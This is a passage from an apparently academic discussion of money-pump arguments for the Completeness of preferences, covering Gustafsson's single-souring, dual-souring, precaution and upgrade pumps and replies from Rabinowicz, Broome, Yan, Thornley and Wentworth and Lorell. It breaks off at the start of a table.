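Rabinowicz (2012) argues in *Value Relations Revisited* that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. His example is the agent that is undecided between two complete rankings. Each trade is an improvement according to one of the rankings, so neither is irrational, but both rankings put A above A-, so making both trades is irrational.

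Gustafsson objects, as he does to Peterson, that this assumes a short-sighted agent. Rabinowicz suggested in reply that the agent might be wrongly confident that it would keep B. That answers the objection about short-sightedness, but Gustafsson has a more general one.

Suppose that rationality forbids making both trades but permits each one separately. At node 1 the agent may leave A, because it could still keep B. At node 2 it may take A-, because that choice is permitted too. The agent can then violate the ban through choices that are each acceptable, and the ban never gives it a reason to choose differently. If the ban instead takes effect at node 2, where the agent is about to complete the forbidden sequence, then taking A- is irrational after all, and Rational Decomposition stands.

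Yan reaches a similar conclusion by asking what such an agent should do, all things considered, at node 2. The verdict on the single choice may conflict with the verdict on the sequence. If nothing settles the conflict, there is no unified answer about what it is rational to do. If the verdict on the single choice always prevails, the verdict on the sequence has no practical force. If the verdict on the sequence sometimes prevails, what the agent should do depends on options that are no longer available, which is the appeal to sunk costs again.

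These arguments assume that the agent decides one node at a time. A ban on a sequence could guide an agent that settled the whole sequence in a single decision. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that a competent agent is exploitable only if it decides at each node separately.

Broome makes a different complaint, that Rabinowicz's solution does not explain what is wrong with the sequence. Rabinowicz thinks that either preference between A and B may be permissible, but that a person's preferences must not form a cycle. Someone who always chooses what they prefer, and who chooses B over A and then A- over B, has cyclic preferences, because they also prefer A to A-. Broome asks why cycles are impermissible. If the answer is that people with cyclic preferences end up with less than they could have had, it appeals to the kind of outcome it is supposed to explain. Rabinowicz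 can say instead that to prefer one thing to another is to favor it more, and that degrees of favoring cannot form a cycle. But then the person who made both trades must have changed their mind in between, and Broome does not think that reconsidering a preference is irrational.

Broome now thinks that one of the two choices is wrong, but that there is normally no answer to which one, much as with the accountant whose preferences are indeterminate. In his view, when someone cannot rank two options, it is vague which is better, just as it can be vague which of two colors is redder. A claim that is true on every way of making "better" precise is definitely true, so a claim of the form "this or that" can be definitely true even if neither half is.

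In the careers example, we can treat each weight on love between 0.4 and 0.6 as one way of making the comparison precise, with the rest of the weight on money. A is better than B if the weight on love is below 0.5, and B is better than A- if it is above 9/19, or about 0.474.

| Weight on love | Order of the careers | Trade for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.474 | A, A-, B | A for B |
| 0.474 to 0.50 | A, B, A- | both |
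| 0.50 to 0.60 | B, A, A- | B for A- |

On every weighting, at least one of the two trades is a mistake, and in a narrow middle range both are. At each end of that range, two of the careers tie and one trade is still for the worse. If all the weights count equally, the trade from A to B is a mistake on half of them and the trade from B to A- on about 63 percent. This fits Broome's idea that wrongness can fall unequally on two choices, neither of which is definitely wrong. It also gives the agent somewhat more reason to keep B at node 2 than it would have if the offer were A itself.

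Someone who insists that the agent has a preference gap in the strict sense cannot give this answer, because it replaces the claim that neither option is at least as preferred as the other with the claim that it is vague which is preferred.

It also leaves open what the agent should do after the first trade. Luke Elson has argued that the student ought now to avoid the second choice, since he ought not to make both and cannot undo the first. Broome replies by changing the example so that both escapes are definitely better than staying. The student ought to take the safe route, but he wrongly stays. The next day he clearly should take the dangerous route, since it is still better than staying, even though he then ends up worse off than he could have been. So the prohibition on making both choices does not always still apply after the first. Thornley's policy could not guide the student here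 either, because it would exclude both the dangerous route and staying. The proof does not cover such a case, since a student with foresight who followed his preferences would have taken the safe route.

Yan rejects the assumption behind all these answers and denies that ending with A- is any less rational than ending with B. His main argument is a comparison with two-person games. Applied to this tree, the game has two parents with identical preferences for their child. One decides whether to trade A for B, and if they do, the other decides whether to trade B for A-. Suppose both trade. The second parent does not prefer B to A-, but the first would have done better to keep A, given that the second was going to take A-. This version is therefore less favorable to Yan than the game he uses, in which each player faces a preference gap whatever the other does. In that game, neither player can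 get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own choice, yet the pair can still end up with something worse than they could have had. Yan concludes that neither player is irrational, and that the same is true of one person choosing at two different times.

Yan supports this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But a prisoner who cooperates makes a sacrifice, whereas an agent that keeps B at node 2 sacrifices nothing by its own preferences. The argument also assumes that a person's earlier and later selves are like separate people. Anyone who thinks people are answerable for how their choices fit together will see that assumption as the point in dispute.

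Yan's reasoning is nevertheless a problem for those who blame the first trade. It seems less rational to trade A for B and then B for A- than to trade A for B and keep B. Both sequences begin with the same trade, so if the rationality of a sequence depends only on the choices in it, the difference must come from the choice at node 2. Gustafsson holds that neither choice at node 2 is irrational. He can condemn both sequences for the trade they share, but he has no obvious way to say that the one ending with A- is less rational.

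### An agent that is sure it would keep B

Some agents know how they would settle a gap. Suppose the love-and-money agent follows a rule of choosing music whenever its preferences leave the matter open, and is certain that it would do so at node 2. Leaving A then amounts to taking B, and the agent has no preference between A and B. It seems to have nothing to guard against, but Minimal Unidimensional Precaution still requires it to keep A.

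Gustafsson replies that the derivation contains no premise about what the agent expects to do. If the four premises are plausible for an agent that is unsure of its later choice, they should be no less plausible for one that is certain. He suspects that the objection seems appealing because it resembles another claim, that an agent with such a rule would be irrational to break it at node 2. That claim would block the derivation, but it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

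The reply shows that anyone who thinks this agent may leave A has to reject a premise, but not that rejecting one would be wrong. Step 2 of the derivation supposes that the agent takes A- after all. This would surprise the agent, because when it left A it was certain, perhaps on good evidence, that it was exchanging one career for another that it did not disprefer. Its choice at node 2 did not go against its preferences either. This is Rabinowicz's amended counterexample, the case in which blaming neither choice looks most reasonable. Someone who agrees can reject Rational Decomposition, if they can explain how a ban on the sequence is supposed to guide anyone. Or they can restrict the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which assumes that the agent knows the decision tree but not that it correctly predicts its own behavior.

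Gustafsson's rule also treats two equally confident agents differently. If the later offer were accountancy at (0, 6), the love-and-money agent would prefer B to it, and precaution would not forbid leaving A. If the offer is A-, at (0, 9), precaution forbids leaving A even for an agent that is just as certain it would keep B, because that certainty comes from a habit rather than a preference. Ordinary backward induction relies on what the agent predicts it will choose, whereas precaution counts every choice that would not be irrational, including ones the agent is sure it will never make.

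## The dual-souring pump: a possible loss on either branch

An agent can escape the single-souring pump by keeping A at the first node. Gustafsson also describes a Dual-Souring Money Pump, credited to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). In this pump, the agent has to make two choices to get A, and its preferences don't settle the second.

At node 1 the agent chooses between going to node 2, where it can have A- or B, and going to node 3, where it can have A or B-. For example, suppose an orchestra offers an accountant at (0, 10) the music career at (10, 0). If the accountant accepts, their old firm will offer to take them back at (0, 9). If they decline, the orchestra will return with a less satisfying post at (9, 0). The accountant knows all this before answering the first offer.

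| At node 1 | At the next node | Ends with | Better version on the other branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes B | Keeps B | B | none |
| Takes B | Swaps B for A- | A- | A |
| Keeps A | Keeps A | A | none |
| Keeps A | Swaps A for B- | B- | B |

Because the agent has a gap between A- and B, and another between A and B-, it can choose the soured career on either branch without acting against a preference. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every node reaches each of the four endings a quarter of the time, so it ends with a soured career half the time. In the single-souring pump it does so only a quarter of the time, because half of its first tosses leave it with A.

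### Why caution does not help

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution applies only when the agent can take some option outright instead of moving on to another choice. In the dual-souring pump, both options at node 1 lead to another choice, so the principle does not apply.

Precautionary backward induction covers more cases, but it forbids a risky branch only if the other branch carries no such risk. Here, the agent may regret either first choice, because taking B could lead to A-, which is worse than A, and keeping A could lead to B-, which is worse than B.

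An agent that knows its own habits is better placed. Let q be the probability that it picks accountancy when it has a gap between the two careers, and suppose again that it judges lotteries by their expected scores. The branches then score as follows:

| | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Take B, then face A- or B | 4 + 1.4q | 6 - 2.4q |
| Keep A, then face A or B- | 3.6 + 2.4q | 5.4 - 1.4q |

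Keeping A scores higher on both weightings if q is above 0.6, and taking B scores higher on both if q is below 0.4. So an agent with a strong enough habit should choose the branch where its usual pick is unsoured. If it always picks music, it can take B, keep it, and lose nothing. The coin-tosser has a q of 0.5, so it has a preference gap between the branches. Gustafsson's precautionary rule doesn't depend on these differences.

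Thornley's policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down also works here. An agent that gave up A may not take A-, and one that declined B may not take B-, so the agent ends up with A or B.

### Gaps that tolerate souring on both sides

The single-souring pump only requires a gap that survives some souring of the option the agent starts with. The dual-souring pump also requires the gap to survive some souring of the other option. If the agent preferred A to every souring of B, it would always keep A at node 3, and that branch could not lead to a loss.

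Weak Insensitivity to Souring guarantees a suitable souring for only one of the two options. Gustafsson gets the other souring from Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity: if X ∥ Y, and X has a souring X- such that X ≻ X- ∥ Y, then Y has a souring Y- such that Y ≻ Y- ∥ X. Together, the two principles imply Strong Insensitivity to Souring, according to which, if X ∥ Y, then X has a souring X- such that X ≻ X- ∥ Y. The weak principle guarantees either this souring of X or a corresponding souring of Y, and in the latter case symmetry guarantees the souring of X as well. Since preference gaps are symmetric, the strong principle applies to Y as well as X.

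The argument for symmetry is that an agent with a gap must be perplexed in some way about how the two options compare. Gustafsson thinks that if the perplexity is great enough for the gap to remain after a small loss on one side, the gap should also remain after a small loss on the other. The principle does not require the two losses to be the same size. With accountancy at (0, 14) and music at (10, 0), the love-and-money agent still has a gap after a cut of up to 7⅓ units in money, but only up to ⅔ of a unit in love.

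At the edge of the gap, however, symmetry can fail, because the gap can survive a slight souring of one option but not of the other. Compare accountancy at (0, 15) with music at (10, 0). Accountancy scores higher when money has the greater weight (9 against 4), but the two tie at 6 when love has the greater weight. If the agent prefers an option only when it scores higher on both weightings, it has no preference here. A small cut in accountancy's salary leaves it without a preference, but any cut in music's love score makes it prefer accountancy.

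Changing how the agent treats ties avoids this result. Suppose the agent weakly prefers one option to another whenever the first scores at least as high on both weightings. It then strictly prefers accountancy at (0, 15), and every remaining gap persists after a small enough loss to either option. In this example, symmetry therefore amounts to assuming that a gap excludes its boundary. That assumption seems modest, and the pump needs only one gap that persists after a small loss to either option, such as the gap between A and B.

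Never existing raises a different doubt about symmetry, since it has no slightly worse version. A preference gap between existing and never existing might therefore persist under souring on one side only. Gustafsson excludes this case by restricting symmetry to prospects that someone could face in a decision, as expected utility theory is restricted. This weakens the argument little, since a money pump has to offer the agent its options in a decision.

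### When a loss is not exploitation

The dual-souring pump puts the agent at risk on both branches, but Gustafsson doesn't consider it a plausible exploitation scheme. The exploiter may only exchange one career for another, which need not benefit the exploiter or harm the agent.

Suppose the agent starts with A. If it ends with A-, it is worse off than if it had declined both offers and kept A. If it ends with B-, it has missed out on B, but declining both offers would have left it with A. It has no preference between B- and A, so it need not regard itself as worse off than before. The coin-tosser is therefore exploited only a quarter of the time, as in the single-souring pump.

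Suppose, as before, that the exploiter values B at c units of money more than A, and that each souring saves it one unit. Its average gain against the coin-tosser is (1 - c)/2, twice that in the single-souring pump, but it still profits on average only if c is less than 1. If a less satisfying music career saves the exploiter nothing, the average gain falls to (1 - 2c)/4, and it profits only if c is less than one half.

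Gustafsson takes the same view of the Three-Way Money Pump, a set-up for cyclic preferences. The job candidate from the dean's scheme first picks one of three branches, and on each branch they then prefer to pay $20 for a post that another branch offers free. They are certain to pay, but a candidate who starts with the full professorship may end with the assistant professorship minus $20, which they prefer to what they had. This makes their behavior look less irrational, a point Gustafsson takes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

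In both set-ups, the agent may follow a dominated sequence of choices, meaning that it would have preferred the result of another available sequence. Other work also distinguishes this from being money-pumped. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) makes avoiding dominated strategies its main goal and treats immunity to money pumps as a less demanding one. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue against caring whether one knows the odds of a bet. Their pump still makes the agent give up what it could have kept by turning down every offer.

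### Money without end

Gustafsson argues that knowingly taking B- when B was available is not sufficient for irrationality, because that standard would condemn preferences that are clearly rational. The choice may seem foolish regardless of who profits, and Gustafsson admits that money pumps would be much easier to construct if making it were sufficient.

Suppose someone offers you a dollar, then another, and so on without end. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay a dollar more. Whatever you do, there is another option you would have preferred. If you stop, you could have had a dollar more by accepting one more offer, and if you never stop, you could have avoided losing a dollar by refusing the first offer.

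If rationality forbade every dominated sequence, anyone who prefers more money to less would have to violate the ban in this situation. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, that preference would be irrational. The Principle of Unexploitability does not imply this, because it forbids only the plan of accepting every offer. Gustafsson even suggests that the agent should decline the first dollar, on the grounds that any later stopping point would be arbitrary. An agent who does so forgoes any number of dollars without being exploited.

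This shows that a ban on dominated sequences cannot cover every possible decision, but it doesn't show that the ban fails in finite trees. An agent that obeys expected utility theory and looks ahead can always reach a best available plan in a finite tree, so it can always comply with a ban restricted to such trees. In the dual-souring tree, the agent has only four plans, and two of them lead to careers to which it prefers no other available outcome.

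Gustafsson already relies on a principle that goes beyond exploitation, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, under which the musician is irrational to refuse accountancy at the full salary and then accept it at a lower one. In the dual-souring tree, the accountant who declines the orchestra's better post and then accepts its worse one makes the same sort of mistake. The only reason the principle does not apply to the accountant is that taking the better post would not have ended the sequence, since their old firm would still have made its offer.

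If the firm withdrew that offer, the accountant at node 1 could either take B or go on to choose between A and B-. Under the Irrationality of Single Sourings, it would then be irrational to decline B and accept B-. It is hard to see why the accountant should be excused because of an offer they could have refused on a branch they did not take.

The difference might be that the accountant could not secure B at node 1, since they might later have exchanged it for A-. But Gustafsson rejects a similar excuse for people with cyclic preferences. They cannot secure the best outcome at the first node of the Upfront Money Pump because they cannot rely on their later choices, and Gustafsson blames this on the very preferences being criticized. One could equally blame the accountant's difficulty on their preference gap.

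Suppose the wider ban is acceptable, so that in any finite tree it is irrational to end up knowingly with a souring of something one prefers and could have had. The argument against leaving A in the single-souring pump then applies to both branches, because taking B could lead to A- and keeping A could lead to B-.

But these are the only two options at node 1, and they cannot both be irrational, because on Gustafsson's definition an act is irrational only if rationality permits refraining from it. The argument assumed that the agent's preferences were rationally permissible, so anyone who accepts its other premises must reject that assumption. The dual-souring tree would then be a complete argument against preference gaps, with no need for an exploiter.

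Gustafsson builds a longer pump, in which the agent has to pay at the first node, rather than taking this route. A defender of gaps who welcomes that restraint should explain why only exploitation counts, when the accountant's mistake is so similar to the musician's. Or they can accept the wider ban and reject Decision-Tree Separability, as with Thornley's policy.

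## The precaution pump: when caution itself makes the agent pay

An agent with preference gaps can escape the single-souring pump by being cautious and keeping A. Gustafsson therefore builds a longer tree, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the same caution makes the agent pay at the first offer. It is a forcing pump, and Gustafsson's case for Completeness depends on it.

### Four offers

The agent starts with A, accountancy at (0, 10), which scores 6 when money has the greater weight and 4 when love does. The exploiter makes up to four offers, one at a time, and the agent knows about all of them in advance. The sequence ends if the agent accepts an offer, and the agent keeps A if it refuses all four.

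| Node | Offer in exchange for A | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-, accountancy at (0, 9) | 5.4 | 3.6 | A preferred |
| 2 | A--, accountancy at (0, 8) | 4.8 | 3.2 | A preferred |
| 3 | B, music at (10, 0) | 4.0 | 6.0 | gap |
| 4 | B-, music at (9, 0) | 3.6 | 5.4 | gap |

A myopic agent would be safe here. It compares each offer with A, so it refuses the first two. It may then accept B or B-, but neither is a souring of A, so the exploiter can't make it pay for what it already had. Unlike the single-souring pump, which works on myopic agents, this one works only on agents that look ahead.

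Such an agent reasons back from the last node:

- **Node 4.** The choice is between A and B-. A scores higher on the first weighting (6 against 3.6) and lower on the second (4 against 5.4), so there is a gap, and neither choice is irrational.
- **Node 3.** The agent can take B, or refuse it and face the choice between A and B-. It prefers B to B- (4 against 3.6, and 6 against 5.4) and does not prefer A to B-. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution therefore requires it to take B.
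- **Node 2.** Since the agent would take B at node 3, refusing A-- amounts to choosing B. A-- scores higher than B on the first weighting (4.8 against 4) and lower on the second (3.2 against 6), so neither choice is irrational.
- **Node 1.** The agent can take A-, or refuse it and face what is in effect a choice between A-- and B. It prefers A- to A-- (5.4 against 4.8, and 3.6 against 3.2) and does not prefer B to A--. Precaution therefore requires it to take A-.

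The agent ends with (0, 9), although it knew that four refusals would have left it with (0, 10). This violates the Principle of Unexploitability.

The argument relies on precaution at both node 1 and node 3. The agent can keep A only by refusing B at node 3, and precaution makes that refusal irrational, so the agent does not consider A as a possible outcome at node 1. If it could rationally refuse B, then refusing A- might leave it with A, which it prefers to A-. The precautionary form of backward induction would then no longer require it to accept A-.

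The pump uses two preference gaps, one between A and B- and one between A-- and B. Gustafsson obtains the three sourings by applying Strong Insensitivity to Souring repeatedly. Applying it to the gap between A and B yields A- and B-, and applying it to the gap between A- and B yields A--. The derivation needs Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity because the exploiter has to sour both careers.

### A proof that allows for mistakes

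This reasoning assumes that the agent would choose rationally at nodes 2, 3 and 4. But if its conclusion is right, refusing A- is irrational, so the agent can reach those nodes only by making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe this as a standard objection to backward induction. Gustafsson accepts that someone who has just acted irrationally need not keep trusting their own rationality.

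The objection can block a pump. In one of Gustafsson's examples, the dean makes the candidate with cyclic preferences three offers, repeating any offer the candidate refuses. If the candidate would choose rationally throughout, they end up paying for the full professorship they started with. But suppose they expect that, after accepting the first swap, they would irrationally refuse every later offer and be left with the assistant post. They should refuse the first swap, because refusing leads to the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post, and the dean gets nothing. Accepting the first swap would therefore be a mistake, and the prediction is consistent because all the irrational choices they predict would come after that mistake.

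The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction prescribes in it ends the sequence. The precaution pump lacks this feature, since the agent may refuse A-- at node 2 and go on to node 3. Gustafsson therefore gives a second proof with a weaker assumption. It assumes that, at every node the agent can reach without making an irrational choice, the agent is rational and trusts itself to be rational at all other such nodes. The proof derives a contradiction from each of three suppositions.

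1. Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. It might then take either A or B- at node 4, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse B at node 3. But it can reach node 4 only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition. At least one of the refusals at nodes 1, 2 and 3 is therefore irrational.
2. Suppose the agent can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. The irrational refusal must then be the one at node 3, so it would take B there. At node 2 it might therefore either take A-- or go on to B, and precaution makes it irrational to refuse A- at node 1. But it can reach node 2 only by refusing A-. At least one of the refusals at nodes 1 and 2 is therefore irrational.
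3. Suppose the agent can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. The irrational refusal must then be the one at node 2, so it would take A-- there. At node 1 it is then in effect choosing between A- and A--, and it prefers A-. Refusing A- is therefore irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.

So it is irrational to refuse A-, whatever the agent would do after a mistake.

The candidate's way out does not work here. Suppose the agent expects that if it refused A-, it would be confused enough to refuse everything else too, and so would keep A. If this expectation made refusing A- reasonable, the agent would reach node 2 without having made a mistake. Expecting to keep A, it would reasonably refuse A-- as well. It would then reach node 3, still without a mistake, where the proof assumes it is rational. Given precaution, it would take B, contrary to what it expected.

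The second proof therefore answers a general objection to backward induction, but it does not help against someone who rejects precaution, because the first two steps both rely on precaution.

### Extending the tree to take large sums

The pump as described costs the agent one unit of money. If the gaps persist when the sums change slightly, Gustafsson can extend the tree backwards. The agent first chooses whether to pay the exploiter a large sum to go away. If it refuses, it faces a long series of precaution pumps with gradually smaller payments.

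One such tree for the love-and-money agent puts four new offers before the original four:

1. accountancy at (0, 8)
2. accountancy at (0, 7)
3. music at (9, 0)
4. music at (8, 0)

If the agent refused all four new offers, it would reach the original pump and take (0, 9). The fourth new offer is therefore in effect a choice between (8, 0) and (0, 9), and the agent has a preference gap between them. As a precaution, it takes (9, 0) at the third offer to avoid that choice. This makes the second offer in effect a choice between (0, 7) and (9, 0), which is another gap, so the agent takes (0, 8) at the first offer as a precaution. It now gives up two units at the first offer, although it would still have (0, 10) if it refused all eight offers.

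The exploiter can add more rounds in the same way, each costing the agent another unit. With steps of one unit, four rounds bring the agent's first offer down to (0, 6). The agent has to accept, even though it prefers both A and B to (0, 6) and both are still available later in the tree. A fifth round would reach the edge of the gap, because it would require comparing (0, 4) with (6, 0). With steps of a tenth of a unit, the exploiter could build 94 rounds and take 9.4 of the agent's ten units.

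In the precaution pump, the agent pays the whole amount at the first offer, and rationality, as Gustafsson understands it, requires it to do so. In the repeated single-souring pump, the agent loses its money gradually and could stop at various points without acting against its preferences.

### The premises

Gustafsson's argument for Completeness has ten premises.

| Premise | What it supports | What follows if it is false |
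|---|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | Some souring of A or B leaves the gap open. | The gap may behave like indifference, and the agent can safely refuse A-. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | The gap tolerates a souring of either career. | The agent may prefer A to every B-, so it can refuse B without risk. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to refuse B and then take B-. | Precaution has no basis at node 3, and A stays within reach. |
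| Principle of Rational Decomposition | At least one of those two choices is irrational. | Only the combination may be at fault, so the agent may refuse B. |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | Refusing B is irrational whatever the agent does next. | Refusing B may be fine for an agent that goes on to keep A. |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Past refusals do not make it irrational to take B- or A--. | Having refused a better version can rule out a worse one. |
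| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices | The agent takes its later choices into account at node 1. | The agent may simply compare A- with A and refuse. |
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to end with A-. | The agent pays but violates no requirement of rationality. |
| Possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | An agent could face these offers in this order. | The tree says nothing about the agent's preferences. |
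| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | A forced loss in one possible case makes the gap irrational in every case. | The gap may be a handicap in this tree and harmless elsewhere. |

Gustafsson derives Minimal Unidimensional Precaution from the third to sixth premises. Someone who finds that principle plausible in itself can assume it directly and drop the third, fourth and fifth. Separability is still needed, because the agent must be free to take B- at node 4. Assuming the principle shortens the list of premises, but it also removes the argument that could persuade someone who doubts it.

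The last five premises also appear in Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, although that argument needs a different decision tree to be possible. Anyone who rejects Separability or Preferential Invulnerability therefore cannot use that argument either. The first five premises are specific to the argument for Completeness, so a defender of gaps can reject one of them and still use the Upfront Money Pump against the candidate with cyclic preferences.

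Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent can therefore have complete preferences without having compared every possible pair of careers, which no human mind could do. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a procedure for adding any two it is given. Someone who has never thought about accountancy and music has a preference gap only if they would still rank neither career at least as high as the other after comparing them.

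### How much depends on precaution

The main objection is that the agent could refuse every offer. It prefers A to A- and A--, so its preferences support the first two refusals. It has a preference gap between A and each of the music careers, so the other two refusals don't go against its preferences either. It would then keep A, and it doesn't prefer any other option in the tree to A.

The agent pays only because it guards against its own later choices. It would take B at node 3 because it might otherwise choose B- at node 4, and it takes A- at node 1 because it might otherwise choose A-- at node 2. But it can refuse both B- and A-- without acting against a preference.

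Under precaution, the agent also ignores how likely it is to make these choices. Suppose the agent judges lotteries by their expected scores, and let q be the probability that it would keep A at node 4. Refusing B then has expected scores of 3.6 + 2.4q and 5.4 - 1.4q, while B scores 4 and 6. The agent prefers to take B only if q is below one-sixth, so it must be more than five-sixths sure that it would take B-.

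The condition at node 1 is similar. Suppose the agent would take B if it reached node 3, as Gustafsson argues, and let r be the probability that it would take A-- at node 2. Refusing A- then has expected scores of 4 + 0.8r and 6 - 2.8r, compared with 5.4 and 3.6 for accepting it. The agent prefers to pay only if r is above 6/7. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it has a preference gap meets neither condition, yet precaution requires it to take B at node 3 and to pay at node 1.

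An agent that always keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer can predict that it would refuse all four offers and keep A, so it strictly prefers refusing A- to accepting it. To make this agent pay, Gustafsson has to maintain that its habit is irrational at node 3, where it would refuse B. But in the single-souring pump, the same habit leads the agent to do what precaution requires.

Precaution may seem more obvious than it is because it is trivial for agents without gaps. Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences, prefers X to X-, and does not prefer Y to X-. By Completeness, X- is at least as preferred as Y, so by Transitivity the agent prefers X to Y as well. Moving on can then lead only to something worse than X, so the agent should take X. This reasoning fails for an agent with gaps, which may still lack a preference for X over Y even if it does not prefer Y to X-,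 so the principle needs an independent defense for such agents.

The two weightings also give a reason to doubt Gustafsson's argument. An agent that always used the money-leaning weighting would refuse every offer and keep A, while one that always used the love-leaning weighting would refuse the first two offers and take B. Neither would accept A-. In the single-souring pump, each trade is an improvement on one weighting, but here precaution requires a payment that is a mistake on both. However, the agent's preferences don't require it to use the same weighting at every node, and the argument relies on this.

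Gustafsson's best reply is that being able to keep A does not settle whether an agent may rationally rely on keeping it. At node 4 the agent has no preference between A and B-, so Gustafsson thinks it can rationally drop a plan to refuse everything and take B-. He accepts that taking B- would make its earlier refusal of B look irrational, but denies that this matters at node 4. If he is right, nothing at node 4 guides the agent away from B-, and it can prevent the mistake only by taking B at node 3.

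Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* offers an alternative to this kind of caution, a policy of never choosing anything worse than a rejected option. Under this policy, an agent that has refused A- will refuse A--, and one that has refused B will refuse B-. The policy alone does not forbid accepting A- at node 1, because the agent has not yet turned anything down. But if the agent can trust itself to follow the policy, it can foresee that refusing A- will leave it with A or B. It prefers A to A- and does not prefer A- to B, so even the precautionary form of backward induction requires it to refuse A- rather than pay.

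In an online discussion of this proposal, Gustafsson replied that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences. That is true, but it doesn't count against having a preference gap, because an agent with a gap can follow the policy with the preferences it already has, whereas it would need to acquire a new preference to follow Gustafsson's advice. The argument for Completeness works only if complete preferences are the only way to avoid the loss, and Gustafsson's reply allows that the policy avoids it too. Gustafsson's stronger objection is still that the policy violates Separability.

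This pump is forcing only because of the precaution principle. Without the principle, the agent may refuse B and keep A, so nothing requires it to accept A-. The four-node tree would then be a worse scheme for the exploiter than the single-souring pump, because it opens with two offers that are plainly worse than what the agent has. However, the principle is supported by an argument with four premises, and a critic needs to say which of them is false.

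The Irrationality of Single Sourings looks the most vulnerable, because the pump needs it to justify precaution at node 3. An agent that starts with A, refuses B and then takes B- has only missed a better music career, which Gustafsson does not count as exploitation in the dual-souring pump. Someone who thinks that only exploitation makes a sequence of choices irrational therefore has no reason to accept precaution at node 3. They can allow the agent to refuse B, which keeps A available, so the pump no longer forces the agent to pay.

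For someone who accepts the broader principle, precaution requires the agent to accept A-, and the Principle of Unexploitability forbids it to end with A-. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can always satisfy both, but the love-and-money agent cannot. Gustafsson concludes that the gap is irrational. A defender of gaps can instead take the conflict as evidence that rationality does not require precaution of agents with gaps. Precaution is trivial for all other agents, so its plausibility in ordinary cases does little to decide between these conclusions.

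## The upgrade pump: missing a free improvement

An agent that refuses all four offers in the precaution pump keeps A and loses nothing. But refusing can be a mistake when an offer leads to something better. Suppose an accountant has career A, at (0, 10), and an orchestra offers them the music career B, at (10, 0). The accountant knows that if they accept, a rival firm will try to hire them back into accountancy on better terms, A+, at (0, 11). At node 1 they can keep A or trade it for B. They reach node 2 only if they choose B, and there they can keep B or trade it for A+.

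The upgrade pump is the single-souring tree with A+, a sweetening of A, in place of the souring. The agent prefers A+ to A (6.6 against 6, and 4.4 against 4), but has preference gaps between A and B and between B and A+.

### A rule that refuses too much

John Wentworth's 2019 LessWrong post *Why Subagents?* describes an agent with preference gaps that keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers what it is offered. Wentworth compares it to a committee that makes a change only if its members agree. The love-and-money agent's committee would have two members, one for each weighting, and the money-leaning member would veto a trade of A for B because its score would fall from 6 to 4. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would be willing to switch back and forth as long as switching was free.

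The rule blocks the single-souring pump at the first offer, but in the upgrade tree it also makes the agent refuse B and so miss A+. The loss can be any size. Even if the rival firm were going to offer (0, 100), the agent would turn down the orchestra, because under the rule it compares B only with A.

This failure does not breach the Principle of Unexploitability. The agent ends with A, which it would also have got by walking away, so nobody has taken anything from it. The Irrationality of Single Sourings does not apply either, because the agent settles for the worse version of accountancy before the better one comes up. In the terms of *There are no coherence theorems*, the agent follows a dominated strategy but is not exploited.

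Keeping A still seems to be a mistake. Gustafsson's objection to a general ban on dominated sequences involved an endless series of dollars, whereas this tree has only two nodes. Precautionary backward induction also counts against keeping A, since moving on could lead to something the agent prefers to A and could not lead to anything worse. So the principle that implied the agent should stay in accountancy in the single-souring pump implies that it should leave in this one.

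### A contract between two pizza eaters

Wentworth at first saw nothing wrong with an agent that never trades across a gap, but later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent has a reason to fill its preference gaps, because it can then do better by its original preferences.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and will get three chances to swap it for another, with a randomly chosen topping each time. They swap only if both prefer the new topping.

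| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two. Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni therefore correspond to A, B and A+. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

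Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. Together they would then rank the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But if they get many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, David will lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David choose at random, when they sign, which vetoes each will give up. With the right probabilities, they can expect as much anchovy as without a contract, but with some of the mushroom replaced by pepperoni, which both prefer.

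The same trick works for careers. Suppose the agent has a one-in-three chance of starting in accountancy and being offered B, and a two-in-three chance of starting in music and being offered A+. It gets only one offer.

| Policy | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
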